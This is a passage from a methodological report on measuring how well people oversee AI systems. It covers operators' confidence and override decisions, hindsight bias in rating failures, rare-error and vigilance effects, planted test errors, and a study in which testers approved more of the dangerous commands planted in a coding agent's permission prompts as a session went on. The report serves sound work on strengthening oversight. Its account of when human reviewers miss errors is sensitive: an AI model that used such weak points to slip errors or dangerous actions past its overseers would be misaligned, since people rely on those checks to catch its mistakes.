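Operator D is perfectly calibrated, but D's ratings are all the same, so they can't help a supervisor find mistakes. Operator E is badly overconfident, yet a supervisor who rechecks every verdict E rated below 95% will find all 20 mistakes. Choosing which verdicts to recheck therefore depends on metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration matters when someone has to take a rating at face value, for instance to decide whether "90% sure" is good enough to skip a second opinion. Overconfidence is also easier to correct than poor sensitivity. A supervisor who knows that E's "90%" means "wrong" can reinterpret the rating, but no reinterpretation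 of D's ratings would show which verdicts are wrong.

Real ratings often resemble neither operator. The programmers described earlier, for example, were overconfident, and their ratings also did little to identify their mistakes.

Working with an AI can disturb both properties. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first experiment, with 246 participants, using a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. This overestimate is evidence of poor calibration, but because it is an average over whole tests, it does not show whether people could tell which of their answers were wrong.

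The system itself can also influence people's confidence. In another experiment that Koch reviews, people's confidence in their own judgements followed an AI's expressed confidence, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone. In a third, with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also found that people can become more confident in wrong answers. Higher confidence therefore doesn't show that oversight has improved, as with the new display in the web-browsing experiment.

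### Knowing when to overrule the system

Operators who keep their own answer when a system disagrees are also judging which of the two is more likely to be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined such decisions in seven studies where clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their "human correction" condition requires the AI to be wrong in more than half of the cases where clinicians kept their own answer against it. The condition did not hold in four of the seven studies. If people never change their answer when the AI agrees with them, the condition amounts to the system-alone standard, because it means that overrides fix more errors than they create.

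Campagner and colleagues link human correction to metacognitive sensitivity, because clinicians whose confidence tracks their accuracy can overrule the AI selectively. They add that correction depends on more than confidence, and their counts from two of the studies support this. In one, 21 medical professionals read electrical recordings of the heart, and in the other, clinicians rated videos of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The percentages for keeping an answer, calculated from the published counts, cover only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

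| | Heart recordings | Colitis videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers right | 59% | 83% |
| AI right | 70% | 80% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when it was right | 86% | 78% |
| Clinicians kept their answer when it was wrong | 59% | 66% |
| Overrides in which the AI was wrong | 41% | 59% |
| Human correction | Failed | Achieved |

The clinicians who read heart recordings were better at knowing when to keep their answers, since they were much more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. They still failed the condition because their first answers were wrong so often that most of their disagreements with the AI were mistakes. The clinicians who rated colitis videos were worse at telling which answers to keep, but their first answers were much more accurate. A low share of justified overrides therefore doesn't show that operators misjudge their own reliability. The tester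 should compare how often they keep right answers with how often they keep wrong ones.

This also casts some doubt on the paper's explanation that the four failures occurred because a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, so the share of overrides that are justified can fall even if clinicians are just as willing to intervene. The seven studies were not designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

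### Noticing errors without doubting the system

Operators may judge individual outputs well without changing their opinion of the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people who received true claims from a helpful AI assistant with people who received false claims from an unhelpful one. In two experiments, participants who got no feedback on their answers were less likely to be persuaded by the false claims. But in the final trial, participants with the unhelpful assistant trusted it as much as the other group trusted the helpful one.

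The paper suggests that people felt sure enough to keep their own opinion, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. It adds that people may need authoritative feedback to confirm their suspicion before they doubt a system. That is plausible, but people who resisted a false claim may just have found it less convincing, without consciously recognising it as an error. Asking them after each claim whether they had noticed an error would help to distinguish the two.

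Similarly, participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected most of the AI's labels in the last block, but few reported that the AI had deteriorated. Physicians in a clinic may not learn for months whether a label they rejected was wrong, so they have little evidence to confirm a growing suspicion. A tester should therefore ask participants how much they trust the system separately from asking them to judge its outputs, and give some of them feedback to see whether they report a decline sooner.

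Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor a system across many cases. If physicians go from rejecting two labels in ten to rejecting six, an organisation that counts rejections will see the change even if no physician mentions it. The count alone does not explain the change, but it is a good reason to check a sample of the labels against ultrasound scans.

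## Rating how obvious a failure was

Two physicians who each catch 70% of wrong heart-sound labels may differ greatly in skill if one heard mostly loud murmurs and the other mostly faint ones. To compare them fairly, the tester needs to know how hard each failure was to spot. The quickest way is to ask someone to rate its obviousness, say from 1 (nearly undetectable) to 7 (impossible to miss). This rating is supposed to describe the failure itself, unlike a recognition report, which describes what one operator noticed.

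### What a rating describes

Suppose a cardiologist has just seen the ultrasound scan of a leaking valve, replays the heart recording and gives the murmur a 6. The rating may reflect how loud the murmur is, which is a property of the failure. But it may also depend on the cardiologist, who may have a trained ear and easily hear what a general practitioner would miss, or may have known from the scan what to listen for.

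Nobody can work out from a single 6 how much each of these influences contributed, but a tester can separate them by changing one at a time. If the same cardiologist gives another recording a 2, the recordings probably differ. If general practitioners give the first recording a 3, the rating depends on skill. To measure the effect of knowing the answer, the tester randomly chooses which raters see the scan before they rate.

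### Reading a catch rate against difficulty

The legitimate use of these ratings is to grade test items by difficulty, so that researchers can compare an operator's catch rate with how hard the errors were to spot. For example, if Operators F and G each face 100 planted errors, independent raters can sort those errors into obvious and subtle ones.

| | Operator F | Operator G |
|---|---|---|
| All errors caught | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
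| Obvious errors caught | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Subtle errors caught | 6 of 20 (30%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Catch rate on an equal mix | 55% | 77.5% |

F and G tie overall, but G is well ahead when obvious and subtle errors are scored separately. The gap on subtle errors is probably not due to luck, though the gap on obvious ones could easily be. The tester should weight each operator's catch rates by how common obvious and subtle errors are at work. If 90% of the system's errors there are obvious, F would catch 75% of all errors and G 87.5%. The comparison assumes that F and G reject correct outputs equally often, since a more suspicious operator would catch more subtle errors without being more skilled.

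Grades can also be wrong. If the grades were random, each operator would catch about 70% of both the "obvious" and the "subtle" errors. The tester should therefore check that operators in general catch more of the errors graded "obvious" than of those graded "subtle".

A tester who plants errors can decide how obvious each one will be. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, following a recipe to make each one subtle, clear or blatant. In mathematics, a subtle error was a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one was an equation whose units made no sense. The reviewers were AI systems rather than people, and almost all of them detected more errors, on average, as the errors became more blatant. The programming experiment used a cruder grading of this kind, dividing defects into silent and visible.

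The recipe thus roughly ranked errors within a type, but as Zubeldia and colleagues warn, its labels did not mean the same thing across types. Each type contained about as many subtle errors as clear and blatant ones, but in the astrophysics papers, a reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught about 80% of the numerical errors and only 18% of the citation errors. A tester who compared one operator's results on "subtle" citation errors with another's on "subtle" numerical errors would be comparing very different tasks.

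### Hindsight bias

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more likely beforehand than they otherwise would. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. People who were told how an event ended gave that ending a higher probability than did people who read only the account.

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, repeated the test with 90 participants and scenarios from Fischhoff's later work. In one, scientists treat a hurricane with a chemical that may strengthen or weaken it. Participants who did not know the outcome gave the correct one an average probability of 50%. Those who saw the outcome gave it 59%, although the researchers had explained the bias and asked them to answer as if they did not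 know.

The bias was partly reversible. When the researchers removed the outcome from the screen and asked participants again, their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, even though they had read the outcome a moment earlier. Hiding the answer before asking for a rating may work better than a warning. Two weeks later, participants' estimates mostly followed the last answer they had given, so an early rating made in hindsight might also affect later ones.

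Radiology provides a closer comparison than probability estimates do, because it includes judgments of how visible something is. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) tested software that reads chest X-rays. To make the test fair, the researchers needed to know which abnormalities on patients' CT scans were also visible on their X-rays. Radiologists who had seen the CT scans judged 1,981 of 3,573 abnormalities (55%) to be visible.

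Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may have made these judgements too generous. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which the same software found 70% of the abnormalities that people had marked on X-rays with the help of CT, but 83% of those that readers had marked from the X-rays alone. The first figure was lower because the people with CT scans had marked very subtle abnormalities that are hard to find without CT. A tester who decides in hindsight which failures operators could have seen will similarly make the operators look worse than they are.

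The same problem arises in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality, even jurors can see it, and it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The effect does not require expertise. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which children and adults saw pictures with only a small part uncovered. Those who had already seen a whole picture overestimated how likely a newcomer was to identify it from that part.

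Knowing the answer does not always make a task seem easier. In *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method*, Bourque, Skinner and colleagues (2020) had 49 physicians rate the difficulty and relevance of 203 questions from a medical certification exam, and gave them the answers to about half. The average score derived from the ratings was 61.5 both with and without the answers. But the physicians probably knew many of the answers already, so seeing them would have made little difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that testers can ignore hindsight bias.

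### What people think they would notice

People are also poor judges of what others would notice when not looking for it. In a 2008 study by Levin and Angelone, 88% of people who heard about the gorilla in the basketball video said they would have noticed it. In the original experiment, 42% of those shown the gorilla did. Psychologists call the same overconfidence about noticing changes "change blindness blindness", because people are unaware of how often they miss changes.

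*A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness* (Cullen, Paterson and colleagues, 2024) asked Australian police officers and lawyers about six scenarios based on real experiments. One was about a security-camera operator and a person leaving a suspicious package. About 81% of the police officers and 71% of the lawyers said the operator would notice the person, but only 39% of the experienced observers in the original experiment did.

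Cullen and colleagues caution against comparing these percentages directly. The survey asked whether one person would notice, so if every respondent believed that 60% of people would, they could all sensibly answer "yes". But where fewer than half noticed, the better answer is "no", and most respondents wrongly answered "yes" to the package scenario. Fewer expected a runner to notice an assault while passing it (40% of the police officers and 35% of the lawyers). In the original experiment, 46% of runners noticed.

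People can also underestimate how noticeable a change is. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, filmed a trick in which a magician secretly swaps playing cards. In the subtle version, the cards changed suit but kept their colours. In the obvious one, a mixture of red and black cards became all red. Sixty people learned about both changes, watched the videos and predicted how many viewers would notice. A separate group watched one version without being told about the change.

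| | Subtle change | Obvious change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to notice | 41% | 51% |
| Noticed | 22.5% | 72.5% |

The predictions put the changes in the right order, but the predicted difference between them was 10 percentage points and the actual difference was 50. The predictions were too high for the subtle change and too low for the obvious one. Ratings like these could help a tester sort failures into those that are easier and harder to notice, but not estimate what share of operators would catch each one.

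Raters may make these errors partly because they do not allow for the difference between searching for something and coming across it. Ortega and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people detected changes better when they were looking for them, but a separate group predicting the results expected both conditions to be equally difficult. The difference matters for first failures because the rater knows there is something to find and the operator does not.

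People seem to judge their own performance better on a task they have just done. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, participants detected about 75% of the changes on a display, and their judgements of how well they had done were generally well calibrated. A rater should therefore attempt the operators' task before rating its difficulty.

### Keeping visibility apart from danger

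Even raters who can judge visibility may let the danger of a failure influence their ratings. Suppose software that detects people near railway tracks misses two people who are equally hard to see, one on the tracks and one beside the tracks. If the tester asks "how bad was this mistake?", raters can reasonably call the first miss worse because that person is in more danger. The tester should therefore ask only about visibility.

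Even then, raters may mix up different qualities. The physicians who rated exam questions scored difficulty and relevance separately, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, judged the quality of care in four cases. In three, they rated the care lower when the outcome was bad than when it was good or unknown. Asking about harm and visibility separately is sensible, but the exam ratings show that raters may still mix them up. A tester can avoid the need for ratings by controlling visibility directly, for instance by adding noise to the same heart recording to create easier and harder versions.

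### Why ratings after the reveal cannot show that a failure was detectable

After an accident or a test, an investigator may show operators the failure and ask how obvious it was. Even if they call it obvious, it does not follow that they should have caught it, as the card trick shows.

The 80 people who watched the trick without a warning later learned what had changed and predicted what percentage of others would notice it. Those who had noticed the change predicted 57% on average, and those who had missed it predicted 30%. Predictions did not clearly differ between people who had watched the obvious version and those who had watched the subtle one, although more than three times as many people noticed the obvious change. The 11 people who had missed the obvious change expected only about 25% of others to see it.

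The ratings mostly reflected what had happened to the rater. Operators in a workplace also have reasons to call a failure subtle, since doing so excuses them if they missed it and makes them look skilled if they caught it. Hindsight can have the opposite effect, making a failure seem obvious to someone who had no chance of seeing it. Because these influences can make a rating too high or too low, an investigator cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

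The investigator needs to know whether comparable operators in the same position can catch the failure without being told the answer. If 12 of 20 do, the failure was detectable. If none do, the true catch rate is probably below 14%. Both conclusions hold however obvious or subtle the operators call the failure after it is revealed. Their ratings can still help explain a known catch rate, for instance if they say that a warning light was too dim.

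### Collecting ratings before the answer is known

The raters should have similar training to the operators, but should not have created the planted errors or be about to take the test. They first check a mixture of faulty and correct outputs, as the operators would. For each output, they rate from 1 to 6 how likely it is to be wrong and mark where they suspect the fault is. They do not rate how obvious the fault is at this stage, because they do not yet know whether there is one. A fault is obvious for the purposes of the test if most raters mark it with confidence.

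The tester reveals the faults only after collecting the first ratings, then takes the explanation off the screen and asks how many operators out of ten would catch each one. The tester keeps both sets of answers and uses the later set mainly to distinguish between faults that nobody found, since the earlier ratings provide little information about these. Raters should see several faults before rating any. After watching one version of the card trick, participants also used pictures to predict how many people would notice the change in the other version. They expected 76% to notice the obvious change and 37% to notice the subtle one. These predictions were much more accurate than the ones they made for the version they had watched, perhaps because they had something to compare it with.

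Raters should work independently. *Insights into the Angoff method*, on a common way of setting exam pass marks, reports that group discussion brought judges' estimates closer to one another but no closer to the students' real results. Showing raters how previous operators performed is not a good solution either. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* cites studies of medical exams in which judgements of difficulty were close to random without performance data, and judges who had the data may have copied them.

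### Agreement and accuracy

The tester then calculates how closely the raters agree. For ratings on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from disagreement and chance. If the test will use the average of several raters, the tester should report the ICC for that average. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of surgeons' X-ray scans, uses common cut-offs: below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or more is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. For categories such as "easy", "medium" and "hard", a kappa statistic measures agreement beyond chance. The physicians who rated the exam questions reached a kappa of only 0.10 for difficulty after 35 minutes of training.

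Averaging ratings from more people makes the result more reliable. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers estimated what percentage of borderline students would answer each of 120 questions correctly. The reliability of the average was 0.74. The researchers calculated that it would be 0.53 with four teachers and 0.85 with twenty.

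But agreement does not show that the raters are right. The teachers' average estimates correlated only 0.44 with the share of students who answered correctly. The standard correction for unreliable ratings raises this to 0.51 (0.44 / √0.74), so even averaging the estimates of an unlimited number of similar teachers would leave most of the differences in difficulty unexplained. A panel of five language models did somewhat better, at 0.55, so models might be useful for a first sorting of written items.

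Airport security is closer to oversight. Many airports insert images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage to test their screeners. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 professional screeners rated how difficult such objects were to recognise. Their agreement was excellent (ICC = 0.89). For objects inserted into bags, however, the ratings correlated only 0.48 with how often screeners had missed the same objects over a year.

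Part of the gap arises because the miss rate for each object was averaged over many bags, while the screeners rated the object in one particular bag and found it harder when other items lay over it. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend averaging an object's ratings across several bags, or using its miss rate if there are enough data. The screeners also knew that every image contained a threat and could press a button to put a red frame around the threat, so they were rating in hindsight.

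The last check is to give the same failures to a second group of operators and compare their catch rates with the ratings. This group must not include the operators being measured, because the ratings would then depend on the performance they are meant to help interpret. If Operator F's results alone determined the ratings, every failure F missed would be rated hard, and F would appear to catch every easy one.

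### When to measure difficulty instead

The catch rate of a separate group directly measures how hard a failure is to detect. It should replace the rating whenever the test will decide which individuals may work as overseers, someone claims that a failure was detectable, or the ratings fail to predict catch rates, however well the raters agree.

Twenty people per failure are enough to sort failures roughly by how obvious they are. A failure that 80% of operators catch will almost always rank above one that 40% catch, but failures with catch rates of 60% and 50% will end up in the wrong order about one time in four. For a failure that half of operators catch, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 people, 10 with 100 and 7 with 200.

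Educational testers often put difficulty and ability on one scale with the Rasch model. For oversight, the chance that an operator with ability θ catches an error of difficulty β would be

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An operator with an ability of 1 catches 73% of errors with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of those with a difficulty of 2. The tester can therefore compare operators who faced different sets of errors, if the sets overlap enough to link the results. Stable estimates need a lot of data. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) dropped questions with fewer than 100 responses, and *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) dropped those with fewer than 200. Most organisations have fewer operators than that and will have to use a few broad grades instead. The model also does not cover false rejections, which the tester must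 still report.

Once testers have measured how detection varies with a property such as size, they can sometimes use that property to grade items that nobody has tested. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues classed lung nodules smaller than 6 mm as not visible on an X-ray, partly because radiologists in an earlier experiment with a model chest had found 82% of nodules at 10 mm, 66% at 8 mm and 14% at 5 mm. A tester could similarly measure how the catch rate for murmurs varies with loudness, then grade new recordings by loudness.

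Difficulty measured with the separate group applies only to similar people working in similar conditions. The GPT-5.5 reviewer caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics but nearly 60% of those in machine learning, perhaps because its training covered that literature better. If the separate group is made up of specialists, or of people who know that every recording contains an error, their catch rates will make the failures look easier to catch than they are for a general practitioner in routine work.

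## Checking that test results hold in daily work

If errors were as rare in a test as in ordinary work, the test would take too long. If 0.5% of a system's outputs are wrong, an operator would have to review about 11,800 outputs to see 59 errors. Testers therefore use short sessions with many errors, where people tend to catch a larger share of them than they do at work.

Part of the difference is a sensible response to errors being rarer at work. Suppose an operator has a sensitivity of 2, considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false rejection, and always uses the best criterion. They will catch 98% of errors in a test where half of the outputs are wrong, but only 31% at work, where 0.5% are wrong. Their false-rejection rate also falls, from 56% to 0.6%. Long shifts, other duties and having seen the system succeed thousands of times can weaken operators' checking further.

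### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms and road hazards.

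*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. They also decide sooner that there is none and look at fewer objects before deciding.

Operators may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Mind wandering can't be the whole explanation,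 because people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that there was no target, while rare targets made people decide sooner. But if it causes many of the misses, a 20-minute test may not reveal the problem, since most people can concentrate for that long when they know someone is assessing them.

In nearly all of this research, people look for a known object in a picture. An operator who checks an AI's legal summary has to reason as well as look, so the effect could be larger or smaller there.

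### Long watches

Detection also declines during a single shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and about a quarter in each later half-hour.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people in such experiments become worse at recognising the signal or only less willing to report it. Suppose an operator catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs in the first hour of a shift, but catches only 60% of errors in the fourth. If the operator rejects 3% of correct outputs in the fourth hour, sensitivity is unchanged at about 2.1 and only the criterion, the threshold for reporting an error, has moved. If the operator still rejects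 10%, sensitivity has fallen to about 1.5. Rest breaks are the obvious remedy for a loss of sensitivity, whereas a reminder that errors do occur might be enough to correct a shift in the criterion.

Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell over time mainly in fast tasks where people had to compare each signal with one held in memory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. People make so few false alarms in these tasks that the false-alarm rate can barely fall. If they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, only the hit rate drops, which looks like lost sensitivity. Oversight tests can have the same problem. To find out whether operators in a particular job are losing sensitivity or only becoming stricter, a tester needs hundreds of correct outputs from each part of the shift, or ratings instead of yes-or-no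 answers.

The signal in Mackworth's vigilance experiment lasted only a moment, while an AI's output usually stays on the screen until the operator moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the older vigilance experiments and medical screening. The older results therefore apply more directly to someone watching a self-driving car than to someone reviewing documents.

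Researchers have tried to measure air traffic controllers' vigilance directly, through brain activity, eye movements and heart rate. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most of them with 10 to 30 participants in simulators. The statistical models in these studies classified people's state with 64% to 100% accuracy, but researchers had usually trained and tested each model on the same people. No study met all four of the review's minimum criteria for using such a system at work: it must work on new people, work during real shifts, have a known sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and trigger a specified action.

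The third criterion matters because lapses are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. If a controller is inattentive for 20 minutes in every 1,000, the monitor has an overall accuracy of 90% but raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. For now, it seems safer to limit the length of a watch and measure the catch rate late in it than to rely on such a monitor. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period.

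### Systems that are nearly always right

People also check a system less when it has been consistently reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the engine faults the automation missed when its accuracy stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its accuracy switched between high and low every ten minutes. The problem did not appear when volunteers only had to watch the gauges, which suggests that those with other tasks had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

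An operator who only checks outputs during a test may do much better than they would at work, where they also answer the telephone and talk to patients. The test should include those other duties.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

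Complacency could explain the drop, since the earlier prompts had given testers little reason for suspicion. Fatigue or the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain it, and the experiment could not separate these three explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who worked through more than 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

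### Projected threats at airports

Airports have the longest experience of testing operators during ordinary work. They insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was an inserted image. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag, so the test does not let a real bag through unexamined.

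Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They split each screener's results into two halves and compared the catch rates. On average, a screener had to see 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats, and ideally 0.9, which took 481.

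The number of threat images needed to measure screeners reliably depends heavily on how hard the images are. Over the four years, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because screeners caught so many threats that their scores became hard to tell apart. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Screeners' results on odd and even days had a correlation of only 0.33 after seven months for cabin baggage, where nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, compared with 0.70 after one month for checked baggage, where the images were harder. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

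To check whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real threats, Buser and colleagues compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those with higher projection scores found more. If an average screener catches 79%, one whose score is a standard deviation higher would catch roughly 85%. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

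However, a projection score is a poor guide to how many real threats a screener will catch. Screeners caught a higher share of projected threats than of threats in the covert tests, so a screener who scores 90% will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. Some projected images are easy to recognise as artificial, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one airport judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. The scores also don't cover searches by hand.

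Scores based on projected threats also lack a proper false-rejection rate. A screener who stops a bag with no projected threat may have seen a real weapon or a bottle of water, or made a mistake, and the system does not distinguish these. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% between screeners, so some of those with high scores may have just pressed the button more often. To measure false rejections in checked baggage, the system can show complete images of bags that staff know to be harmless. The equivalent for AI review is to plant some outputs that experts have confirmed as correct.

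### Planting errors in the daily review of AI outputs

Suppose an operator reviews 200 AI outputs a day and a tester plants four errors among them. After 15 working days, the operator has faced 60 planted errors. If they caught 48, their long-run catch rate is probably between 68% and 88%. A tester could use this result to notice an operator who has stopped checking, but not to rank colleagues. If operators differed as much as the airport screeners did, a score based on 60 errors would have a reliability of about 0.53.

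The next table converts the airport's averages into working days.

| Reliability of an individual score | Planted errors needed | Days at four a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 120 |

Planting more errors would shorten the wait, but it also makes errors more common, so the operator may search more carefully than they would without the test. If 0.5% of the real outputs are wrong and the operator meets one real error a day, planting four more a day raises the error rate to about 2.5%.

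Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding displays that contain a target helps people find rare targets. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays without raising false alarms. In later experiments, the improvement was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the added displays. With or without feedback, the improvement seemed to come from people believing that targets were more common.

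Planted errors may help operators catch real ones, which is mostly good for employers. But the resulting score measures how well operators do while they regularly face planted errors, so if an organisation plants errors for a month, certifies its staff and stops, their catch rate may fall. The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of error planted. An operator who keeps meeting planted wrong dates might get better at spotting wrong dates but not invented quotations.

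Other studies are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

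A tester can measure how planting errors affects operators by planting them at different rates. The tester randomly assigns operators to receive either four planted errors a day or one a week, which is few enough to barely change how often they see errors. Twenty operators in the weekly group would still face 60 planted errors in three weeks. If that group catches a much smaller share, frequent planting is making operators more attentive, and the lower figure is the better estimate of the share they catch in ordinary work. Someone has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

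### What override logs can show

The catch rate can be no higher than the override rate (the share of outputs that operators reject) divided by the error prevalence. If 2% of outputs are wrong and operators override 1% of all outputs, they catch only half of the errors even if every override is justified.

The table shows what different override rates could mean for 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

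| Override rate | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 errors caught, no correct outputs rejected | No errors caught, 10 correct outputs rejected |
| 2% | 20 errors caught, no correct outputs rejected | No errors caught, 20 correct outputs rejected |
| 10% | 20 errors caught, 80 correct outputs rejected | No errors caught, 100 correct outputs rejected |

As with the agreement rate, then, neither a low nor a high override rate shows that operators reject the right outputs.

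Estimating a catch rate from the log requires an expert to check samples of both overridden and accepted outputs. Suppose an operator reviews 4,000 outputs in a month and overrides 40. An expert checks all 40 and finds that 30 were wrong. The expert also checks 400 of the 3,960 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds four errors. That suggests the operator missed about 40 errors in total and caught 30 out of about 70, or 43%. Because the sample of accepted outputs contained only four errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 74%. But the estimate uses errors that occurred in normal work, at their usual frequency, and the operator did not know that anyone would check. If planted errors give a catch rate of 90% for the same month, they are probably too easy to spot.

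The override rate is a weak measure of oversight, and it becomes useless once managers set a target for it. If they require at least 2%, an operator can reject one output in 50 without reading any, and will catch about 2% of errors by chance. If they want less than 2%, the operator can comply most easily by approving more outputs. Targets for catching planted errors are harder to game, but operators can warn each other about the errors or learn to recognise old ones. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their projection scores. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose over four years because screeners got better at detection or because they became familiar with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

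### Following operators over months

Passing a test in January is weak evidence that an operator can still oversee the system in December, because operators may lose skills they no longer practise and the system's errors may change with each new version. The tester should therefore track the catch rate on planted errors and the false-rejection rate every month, and measure the unassisted baseline every few months.

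The two kinds of measurement help to explain a decline. If operators catch fewer errors but are as accurate as before when working without the system, they are probably paying less attention to its outputs. If their unassisted accuracy has fallen too, they may have lost some of the knowledge they need to check those outputs. The planted errors must stay equally difficult, because operators would catch fewer errors in a harder set even if their oversight had not declined.

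Small declines in one person are hard to detect. If each operator sees 80 planted errors a month, comparing two months would reveal a fall in one operator's catch rate from 80% to 65% only a little more than half of the time. Pooling results for a team of ten would reveal a fall from 80% to 74% about four times out of five. So a monthly chart is better for noticing that a team or an interface is getting worse than for deciding which operator to retrain.

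### People who approve an agent's actions

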